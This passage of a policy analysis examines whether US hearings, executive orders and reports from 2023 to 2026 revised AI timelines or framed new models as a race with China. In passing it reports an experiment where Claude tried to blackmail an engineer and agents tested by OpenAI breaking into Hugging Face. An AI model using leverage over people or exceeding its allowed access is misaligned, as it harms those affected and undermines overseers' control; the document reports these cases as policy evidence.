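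Biden's order did not rank countries, but the plan said that America currently led in AI capabilities. It used this claim about US standing as a reason for safety testing. If American models are ahead, their dangers are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so the government should study them early. If China is eight months behind, testers who find a dangerous ability in an American model have about eight months to prepare before a Chinese model has it, compared with three months on the select committee's estimate.

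Both documents set a goal of leadership, but Biden's included leadership in safeguards, while Trump's plan aimed for dominance through the widest possible use of American technology. The plan also called for the United States to have the leading open models, partly because such models could become global standards. Obernolte and Babin had raised the same worry at the hearing on DeepSeek, so R1 may have influenced this part of the plan most.

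The two documents prepared for faster progress in different ways:

- Biden's order required companies to report on very large training runs and to share the results of safety tests.
- The plan's drafters gave the job of evaluating leading models to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, in partnership with the companies. They also wanted it to examine Chinese models, much as Fist had proposed.
- The plan's drafters called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, because even developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

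Biden's requirements are stronger evidence that officials expected AI to keep advancing, because they imposed legal duties on companies. The plan only recommends actions, and companies could decline testing. Still, its drafters would have had little reason to ask for these evaluations if they had expected AI to stop improving. A search of the plan for only "race" and "dominance" would miss this evidence.

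### Two hearings in September

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defended the plan before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*, he said the United States had held "a comfortable lead" in 2020 but by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly".

Kratsios therefore dated the change to before R1. Epoch AI's figures fit his account of 2024, since Chinese companies took 14 months to surpass GPT-4 but had nearly matched o1 by January 2025. His account of 2020 is harder to assess. Thierer had told the House in April that between 2017 and about 2020 "we all thought China was in the lead". They could both be right, since Kratsios was describing the facts as he saw them and Thierer was describing opinion. But Kratsios had been a senior technology official in Trump's first administration, and his dates put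 the comfortable US lead under Trump and the decline under Biden. Texts written in 2020 are better evidence of what officials thought then than either man's later account.

The subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd of North Carolina, argued that Chinese industrial policy might fail in AI, even though it had worked for electric cars and solar panels, because AI is "a fast changing dynamic field".

A week later, a House Oversight subcommittee heard the most detailed case for fast progress in any of these texts. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation cited METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can perform doubles every four to seven months. According to the committee's record, he said that GPT-5 could do tasks that take a human engineer two hours and 17 minutes. Two doublings would bring that to just over nine hours, so he calculated that agents could handle an eight-hour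 workday in eight to 14 months. His summary left out that METR's figures are for tasks a model completes half the time.

Hammond also thought it plausible that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of the year, although he expected AI's abilities to remain uneven for at least several more years. He attributed much of the recent progress, including the rise of reasoning models, to breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. He said that a method for using it at scale to make language models reason had become public only a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 had offered evidence of such progress in December, and that evidence took nine months to reach a hearing in this form. Hammond recommended that the government monitor the most advanced AI systems in real time.

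Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, sat on the same panel and asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On Hammond's figures, AI would be able to do a full day's work within the first 14 months of that pause. Someone could accept his forecast and still support the pause, for example if they wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, but they would need to ask what federal rules would be in place by then.

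Before Hammond spoke, the chair, Nancy Mace, had noted that experts disagreed about AGI. She also said the United States was in a race for AI leadership and that its companies were at the frontier. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, put into the record a Google article about AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that designs algorithms. The article bears on whether AI can help improve itself, and members rarely submitted evidence about what AI could do.

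### The last orders of the year

On 24 November, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research, using the national laboratories' computers and the government's data. The order described a race for technological dominance and compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. The US-China Commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, but it wanted to build AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission is meant to use AI to make discoveries. The order gave the department 270 days to show its system working on at least one scientific problem. That deadline implies a belief that existing AI was useful to scientists, but not an expectation that AI would improve quickly.

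In December, Trump issued a further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed at state AI laws. In it, he linked US leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and stated that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179. He had actually revoked it three days before Order 14179, on the day of R1's release, so a researcher who relied on the December text would date the revocation too late.

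Officials' own claims about pace in these texts are brief, and none gives a date for AGI or superintelligence. The strongest is probably Rick Crawford's statement in July that companies might soon achieve self-improving AI, and he too moved immediately to the need to get there first. The table covers the main passages in each text, and a dash means they contain nothing of that kind.

| Text | Pace claim | Timeline | Standing claim | Reading of R1 | What it supported |
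|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179, January | – | – | US "at the forefront" | – | Repealing Biden's policies |
| House Science hearing, 8 April | Fist | – | From neck and neck to a lead of under a year | Smaller lag, cheaper methods | Export controls, research, open models |
| House Energy and Commerce hearing, 9 April | Schmidt, Dunn | Schmidt: superintelligence within a decade | Schmidt: China "very close behind" | Smaller lag | More energy, testing (Turk) |
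| Select Committee report, 16 April | Possibly "strategic surprise" | – | US about three months ahead | Smaller lag, through copying | Export controls |
| House Judiciary hearing, May | Toner | Toner reported AGI in two to five years | – | – | Protecting secrets, monitoring companies |
| Senate Commerce hearing, 8 May | – | – | Altman: US slightly ahead | – | Light regulation (Cruz) |
| House communications hearing, 4 June | Matsui | – | Hudson implied a US lead | China's advances | Light regulation (Hudson), state laws (Matsui) |
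| AI Action Plan, July | New risks may come soon | – | US currently leads | – | Fewer rules, data centres, exports, testing |
| Senate Commerce hearing, 10 September | Budd | – | Kratsios: gap had begun to close by 2024 | – | Carrying out the plan |
| House Oversight hearing, 17 September | Hammond | Hammond: full-day tasks in eight to 14 months | Mace: US companies at the frontier | – | Monitoring AI (Hammond), pausing state laws (Fabrizio) |
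| Genesis Mission order, November | – | – | Leadership goal only | – | AI for science |
| Order on state AI laws, December | – | – | Leadership goal only | – | A single national policy |

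## Which official texts revised a timeline?

In the main US texts from June 2025 to October 2026, no official revised an estimate of when AI would reach some level of capability. Some officials discussed AGI and people losing control of AI, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to study where the technology was heading. The closest thing to a revision is in a report by international experts, which isn't US policy.

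### A hearing about winning

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by John Moolenaar, held a hearing on 25 June 2025 on why US AI must lead, and most of the discussion was about China. In the transcript, four of the 14 members who spoke mentioned AGI or superintelligence. A fifth, Nathaniel Moran, used neither term but described AI that does its own research. None of the five gave a date for when such AI would arrive.

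Mark Beall wanted different policies for his two races. For the commercial race, he wanted to keep American technology away from the Chinese military and spread American AI abroad. For the race toward superintelligence, he asked for a classified programme to test whether people might lose control of AI systems. He also suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He tied the talks to a level of capability rather than a year, so somebody would have to notice in time that such systems were close, which is one reason to run the tests.

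Beall's written and spoken statements would be coded differently. In the written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, he wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the country might need a treaty. When he spoke, he left out both remarks and said "strategic challenge" instead of "existential challenge". He also mentioned the San Francisco consensus about how soon very advanced AI might arrive, while the written version doesn't mention timing. A coder with only the written statement would record a stronger warning and no claim about pace.

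Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the most searching question about superintelligence: whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her question passes the substitution test, because the worry remains without the mention of China and Russia, but it contains no date. She had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and who should pay for infrastructure, so she asked for the answers in writing.

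She also said that today's unreliable systems were probably the simplest people would have to deal with in their lifetimes, which implies continued progress but doesn't indicate its pace.

Moran asked Beall what red line the United States couldn't allow China to cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, and he didn't limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then said that America had to win the race. If Beall was right, an American system that crossed the line first would also be dangerous. They didn't have time to discuss what winning would mean in that case.

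Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, linked the two subjects more closely. He said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the 21st century, and he wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Taking superintelligence very seriously can therefore make someone more committed to competition. Dusty Johnson, the South Dakota Republican, reacted similarly. He suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, and he concluded, "We have got to win."

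Ro Khanna came closest to asking about the timing of powerful AI. He asked Jack Clark how soon the government and companies should agree on standard safety tests. Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No member asked what Clark based this date on, or whether the other witnesses, Beall and the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, agreed with it. Mahnken had said in his opening remarks that it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the competition would develop.

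*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, presented the hearing as a turning point, describing a level of awareness among lawmakers that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Testing that claim would require earlier statements by the same members. Only Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted one of his own, and his position at the hearing was consistent with it. In a newspaper article two years before, he had warned about losing an AI arms race and about the lack of agreed guardrails for autonomous weapons. In 2025 he still wanted to win the race, and he wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI.

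Transformer also acknowledged that Washington had shown similar concern in the spring of 2023. Richard Blumenthal asked about superhuman AI that July. The 2025 hearing is good evidence that concern about AGI had reached a committee focused on competition with China, but it doesn't show that any member had revised their timeline for AGI.

The choice of witnesses partly explains this, since one of the three came from an AI company and another from a group that campaigns on advanced AI. But Raja Krishnamoorthi brought up AGI before any witness had spoken, and Neal Dunn arrived with questions about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.

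### Congress orders a forecast

Six months later, Congress did ask for something close to a timeline. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to run it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the other members as senior military leaders, including the second-in-command of each service.

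*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, separates beliefs about the pace of AI from beliefs about US–China standing more clearly than any other US text discussed so far. One paragraph directs the committee to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, "across multiple time horizons". These technologies include the most advanced models, software agents, new chip designs and computers modelled on the brain. The next paragraph covers what America's adversaries are doing with AI, including any attempt to build AGI. An analyst could conclude under the first paragraph that AGI was close and under the second that China was far from it, or the reverse.

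However, Congress did not require a date or a probability, and the section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The committee could satisfy the law by writing that AGI is possible in the medium term, a claim that nobody could later check.

The law doesn't provide for a second forecast either. The committee must meet at least every three months, but it is required to send Congress only one report, by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends that December. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. If that part contains an estimate, readers can compare later estimates with it. The report is due around the time that, on Clark's forecast, companies could build powerful AI.

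A Senate bill from July 2025, in the U.S. Congress collection, had already set the act's deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee. The bill would have allowed more than eight months, but the act became law on 18 December 2025, which left the Pentagon less than four. The final act probably just kept the earlier date, so the short deadline may not be a sign of urgency. The act did change the committee's name from the bill's "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", which could reflect doubts about AGI or simply a wider remit.

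Apparently no one announced publicly that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time. Interest in Congress continued with a proposed amendment of 16 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), which would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to study what AGI would mean for national security. A member of Congress could support the initiative while thinking AGI unlikely.

### The International AI Safety Report

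The International AI Safety Report is a better place to look for changed expectations, because its writers assess what AI can do and return to the same questions in each edition. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who told the Senate in 2023 that he had revised his own estimate. About 100 independent experts wrote the first full edition, published on 29 January 2025, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The writers decide its content, so it doesn't commit the United States or any other government.

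Experts finished writing the International AI Safety Report in early December 2024, before OpenAI announced o3. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, therefore added a note on o3's results, which he took as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the experts stopped writing.

Bengio headed the body that had made the earlier assessment, and his note updated it on the pace of AI in response to a new model. The note came out two days after the market fall over DeepSeek's R1, when most of Washington was talking about China. It didn't change a date, because the body's experts hadn't given one. They had reported that specialists disagreed about whether progress over the coming months and years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

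The second edition, published in February 2026, gives scenarios through 2030 in which progress could slow or level off, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The range is roughly as wide as the one from a year earlier. Comparing the editions shows that AI had become more capable, but not that the experts as a group expected any particular level of capability sooner.

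The comparison also shows why officials might avoid dates even if they have nothing to hide. A large panel could agree only on a range, although it was free to write what it liked and its chair had short timelines. The 2024 House task force, which had 24 members, faced a similar problem.

### Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, is a useful test of whether new models lead officials to talk about competition. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that only selected organisations could use it. Like o3, it was an American model that advanced the frontier, so it both provided evidence about the pace of AI and widened the US lead. Officials could have responded by boasting about that lead.

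According to NDTV Profit's *Donald Trump Cancels AI Order Hours Before Signing*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms in April to discuss the cybersecurity risks. Bessent said publicly that the model was "very powerful". His statement describes what one system can do now and gives no rate, date or earlier expectation, so it isn't a claim about pace.

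Mythos may not have been a surprise either. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks, including in cyberattacks, and Mythos appeared nine months later. An official who believed the plan had no reason to revise anything. Cybersecurity experts also told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with the model were overstated (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

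*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April, called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", where Mythos came up repeatedly. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone there believed that "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He took the race for granted while worrying about where it led.

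Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Nobody is quoted as saying when AI might become dangerous enough to kill us. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, spoke of finding "the house is on fire" in ten years, but he was referring to how long Congress might go without acting and didn't mention any particular level of AI capability.

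Members also meant different things by control. Crane feared AI that does too much harm, while John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because the model judged it immoral. A coder who records "loss of control" should note which of these the speaker means.

Beall, who was also at the roundtable, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security. He had made the same argument in 2025, when he also wrote about a race that nobody could win. One sentence in a news story isn't enough to show that he had since dropped either argument.

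### The order Trump postponed

By May, the White House had drafted an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government examine advanced models before releasing them. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that the administration had been more hands-off until Anthropic unveiled Mythos. That makes the draft order the clearest policy response to a gain in AI capability since Trump took office.

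Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The first statement is a claim about US standing, and the second expresses a goal of keeping the lead. He said nothing about how fast AI was advancing, even though a leap in capability was the reason for the order.

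His explanation may not be the whole story:

- Several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony, according to some of the people who spoke to reporters for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).
- Lobbying by people hostile to AI "doomers" derailed the order, according to the headline of Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).
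- The government and the companies disagreed about the length of the review. Gold and Holmes reported that one draft allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14.

These explanations are compatible with one another. Opponents of the order could have persuaded Trump by telling him that it would help China.

If China was about eight months behind, as the Commerce Department estimated that spring, 90 days is more than a third of the American lead and 14 days is about 6% of it. But a company can train its next model while officials test a finished one, so delaying a release needn't delay development. A later release would also delay Chinese companies that learn by querying American models. Trump's worry makes more sense if "lead" means sales and everyday use, which have to wait for a release.

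Trump signed an order 12 days later, without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed version. If so, either small changes removed Trump's objection or the danger to America's lead had not been the main obstacle. The signed version gives the government up to a month for its review. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

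Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reprints the order, which opens by claiming that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. Trump's order of January 2025 had similarly placed the country at the forefront, so his stated view of US standing hadn't changed in 16 months. The 2026 order also says that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates new national security concerns. It refers to these capabilities as they "evolve", but doesn't say how quickly.

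Trump gave the officials in charge of national security and military networks 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. Deadlines in Biden's 2023 order were commonly 90 to 270 days. The shorter deadline suggests real urgency, although officials can announce a priority within 30 days with little effort. The urgency was also about a danger that already existed, so someone who expected AI to stop improving after Mythos would still have wanted the software in banks and government networks fixed.

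In May, the week of the postponement, Vice President JD Vance said that the president wanted to win the AI race against every other country and that the administration also wanted to protect people.

Official texts can disappear from government websites, so anyone collecting them should save copies. In early May, the Commerce Department's standards agency announced that major companies would share unreleased models with the government for testing. Gold and Holmes found that the announcement was gone from the department's website by 21 May.

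### Defence officials and the lead

Defence and intelligence officials focused mainly on which country leads. In their threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field". They judged that China aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That judgement implies that the United States still led. Ted Cruz also gave 2030 as China's deadline in a 2025 speech.

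The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." He meant staying ahead in how well the armed forces use AI, for instance to choose targets and respond faster. He could want that advantage even if AI models stopped improving.

### AI agents, an accord and talks with China

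METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July. The break-in was evidence about whether companies can control their systems, but apart from the fact that the agents were American, it was little evidence of whether the US or China was ahead.

*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that by late August work had stalled on an order to create a public-private organisation to supervise the release of AI models. At the same time, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. The order might have helped prevent another break-in by American agents, but the ban would not have.

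In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, citing safety. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest between the United States and China and wanted as little regulation as possible. He and his allies also dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Much of their response was about US–China standing rather than the speed or safety of AI development.

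Yet in the same month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which summarises a report by India Narrative. This agreement makes little sense if only winning matters. An incident channel is useful whichever country leads, because an AI system that escapes control in one can do damage in the other. Beall had proposed a narrow dialogue of this kind 15 months earlier, but only if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Neither government is reported to have said that such systems appeared imminent.

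On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up on problems. The law doesn't require any of this, though Trump called it morally binding. Nothing in the IANS account suggests that the accord includes a forecast.

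Trump's new AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, met for the first time in October. According to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They also planned a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. "Model control" may mean keeping AI from acting against its makers' wishes, or it may mean controlling who has access to a model. The task force will ask the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on the risks, which could include dates. Trump was still rejecting regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States against China.

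Officials spoke about danger in 2026 and acted on it, but the US lead remained Trump's reason for not going further. The table shows what they emphasised on each occasion.

| 2026 | Text or statement | Timeline | Standing or leadership goal | Danger or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Threat assessment | – | China wants to displace the US by 2030 | AI in recent conflicts |
| April | Bessent on Mythos | – | – | Bank cybersecurity |
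| 16 April | House roundtable | – | Beall: US could lose its edge | Crane: "our own destruction" |
| 21 May | Trump on the postponed order | – | US leads China and "everybody" | – |
| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | – | US "continues to lead" | Cyber defence, early testing |
| September | Trump on a slowdown | – | Contest with China | Called overblown |
| September | US–China agreement | – | – | Dialogue, incident channel |
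| 29 September | White House accord | – | – | Audits and internal controls |
| October | Task force's first meeting | – | Trump: rules would help China | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control" |

The empty timeline column is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the entries rest on news accounts and a reporter may leave out a vague remark about timing. However, a dated forecast of superintelligence from a president or cabinet member would probably have made headlines.

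Researchers who extend the table will have to account for a change in official vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents. Officials who used the word "superintelligence" before then usually meant AI far beyond human ability, but the same word may now refer to an ordinary chatbot. A search for it would therefore show a surge from October 2026 even if nobody's expectations had changed. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, coders will have to infer the intended meaning from context.

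## Why did events so often lead to talk of competition?

Events led to talk of competition less often than the question implies. After GPT-4, senators mostly talked about regulation. Officials talked about China after R1 but barely mentioned o3. Mythos led the White House to draft a safety order, which President Trump then postponed, citing the American lead. The remaining questions are why even American models sometimes led to talk about China, and why no official revised a predicted date for advanced AI.

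Talk of an AI race is also older than any of these models. In the autumn of 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, Ted Cruz warned a Senate hearing that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others would put the United States at a disadvantage, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. New models can't have started this talk, but they have given officials occasions for it. Seven explanations have some support, and several could be true at once.

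### R1 was news about China

Perhaps officials read R1 correctly, as evidence about US–China standing and not about the pace of AI. If officials follow the evidence this way, Chinese models should lead to claims about standing and American models to claims about pace.

R1 fits, and so does much of what senators said after GPT-4. But analysts in Washington soon treated American models as a matter of national rivalry too. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, Iyengar's *Who's Winning the AI Race?* (2023) discussed which country was ahead. In April, *To Stay Ahead of China in AI, the U.S. Needs to Work* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), moved directly from the "gold rush" that followed ChatGPT to geopolitical stakes that were "even greater". Looking back that December, Iyengar wrote in *The Year Policymakers Woke Up to AI* (2023) that talk of competition had started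 with companies but "quickly expanded" to countries. None of these are official texts, but they show that talk about China could start without the release of a Chinese model.

This explanation also fails for o3, which should have prompted many claims about the pace of AI but prompted almost none. Some officials also drew conclusions from R1 that it didn't support. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. R1 was good evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the second, which depends on whether Biden's order had been slowing American companies.

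### Officials had no timeline to revise

The main orders and strategies gave no date for AGI, so when o3 or Mythos came out, no office had an estimate to check or revise. If the lack of an estimate is what prevented revisions, then revisions should appear where people had already given one. They do in two cases: Yoshua Bengio's testimony to the Senate and the intelligence agencies' estimates of Iran's nuclear programme.

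Some officials did have views about timing. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His "now" implies that something had changed, but he was rejecting other people's expectation, not revising a timeline of his own. Transformer also reports that important members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, and that the belief that it was imminent spread in the policy circles around them. Some of these officials may have had private timelines that changed without any official text recording it.

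This explanation leaves the missing timelines unexplained. Officials could have asked for forecasts in 2023. They may have avoided dates because a wrong one would be embarrassing. They may also have dismissed superintelligence as science fiction, which is how Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect policymakers to respond without concrete evidence of it (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The lack of a timeline also doesn't explain why officials talked about China instead of, say, jobs.

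### Some committees exist to watch China

Members of the House select committee on China and the US-China Commission will ask what any new model means for China, much as an agriculture committee would ask what it means for farms. Discussion of the same technology should therefore differ between committees. It did in 2023, when, in hearings five weeks apart, the House Science Committee heard about rankings and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard about licences.

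A committee's task also affects how its witnesses measure things. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a hearing where the select committee's chair, John Moolenaar, warned about Beijing dominating AI. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told members that computing power was the most important input to winning. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said people used to put China about seven months behind. Measuring the gap in months is useful for tracking a rival, but not for deciding whether an American model is safe.

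Witnesses tend to answer the question a committee asks, even when they correct the committee. Chan told the select committee that distilling American models could not fully explain China's progress. He pointed to original research in Chinese papers and to the number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences, who made up as much as half of the total at one conference in 2022. His answer was a more accurate account of how China had caught up, but it kept the discussion on that subject.

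However, members bring up the race just as readily in committees with no such task. In January 2026, Roll Call found members invoking it at a Ways and Means subcommittee and at a Small Business subcommittee on rural development. Congress also created the China panels because its members were already worried about China, so that earlier worry explains part of what looks like the effect of a committee's task.

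### Some legal powers require a foreign threat

A president who wants to restrict business without new legislation needs an existing law that allows it, and some of those laws require particular findings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, lets the president block transactions only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

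President Biden used this act on 9 August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. In *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023), he found that "countries of concern" were pursuing "comprehensive, long-term strategies" to advance sensitive technologies. China was the only such country listed. His *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Addressing United States Investments* (Biden, 2023) repeated the statute's phrase about an unusual and extraordinary threat. He would have needed to find such a threat whether he expected AI to advance quickly or slowly.

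Such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Trump renewed this one in August 2026, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). A count of official statements about foreign AI will therefore include a new one every August as long as presidents keep renewing the emergency, even if nobody has changed their mind.

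The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the testing and reporting rules in Order 14110, requires a connection to national defence but not an enemy. Congress has defined national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure, so Biden could use the act for dangers from American models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that the fit was odd because a Cold War defence law supported an order driven by concerns such as discrimination and lost jobs.

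One section of that order used both kinds of power, which allows a small comparison. The reporting rules for American developers rested on the Defense Production Act, while two subsections about foreign customers of American cloud companies rested on an existing emergency over cyberattacks. In his message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden justified those two subsections by citing the danger that foreigners might train large models for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". So he cited a foreign threat where the law required one. But the comparison is imperfect, because a rule about foreign customers would mention foreigners under any law.

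Legal powers can't explain most of the talk about competition. Members of Congress don't need any to make a speech, and Biden cited no emergency power in his January 2025 order on data centres and power, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Yet he argued in its first section that building AI in America would help keep powerful systems from adversaries. Trump cited none either in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, which also opens with American leadership, according to the Federal Register. His 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so he hardly needed a foreign threat to justify it, but he still opened it by claiming that the United States leads.

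### Both parties can use the argument

A bill presented as a way to beat China can attract votes from people who would otherwise oppose it. If officials talk about the race for this reason, we would expect them to cite it in support of policies they already wanted, and sometimes of policies that conflict with each other. Roll Call's April 2026 report contains examples of both.

| Member of Congress | What the race was a reason for |
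|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | Letting the president waive some environmental rules for refining critical minerals |
| Andy Barr, Republican | More coal, to power data centres |
| Jake Ellzey, Republican | Investment in energy for data centres |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China |
| Brian Mast, Republican | Location checks on exported chips |

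At a hearing about broadband permits, Guthrie also compared how quickly the two countries build high-speed railways. Barr represents part of Kentucky, a coal state, so he probably did not come to support coal because of a language model.

The conflict is clearest over chips. Meeks accused the Trump administration of giving away America's advantages by letting China buy some less advanced chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Both men wanted America to win. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported the same pattern at a conference in Washington, where officials and executives agreed that America must win but disagreed about chips, regulation and safety.

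People who work on these bills openly describe using competition with China to advance other policies. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it "to unlock" other policies, which Congress ought to judge on their merits. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, said in Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A guest on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* recalled the same thing happening outside AI, where even rural broadband "ended up having a China element to it".

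Voters are probably not the main audience for talk of competition. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI as critical. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 80% said they were concerned about AI, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. The two surveys asked different questions, but an official who only wanted to repeat the public's concerns would presumably talk more about jobs.

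People can sincerely believe an argument that is also useful to them. Controls on chips for China are about China, and a senator can believe in a race while noticing that talking about it wins votes. The argument may also be becoming less persuasive. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, called it "commonplace" and worried that members kept repeating it without saying what their strategies were.

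### Companies gain from it

AI companies can use the race to ask for fewer rules and more public money. Mark Zuckerberg argued for fewer rules in 2018, when he told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI came closer to asking for public money when he told a House panel that the country that integrated AI fastest into warfare would win. His company received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, according to Transformer.

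The argument can be used to support many different policies. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those on government adoption of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Google told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition.

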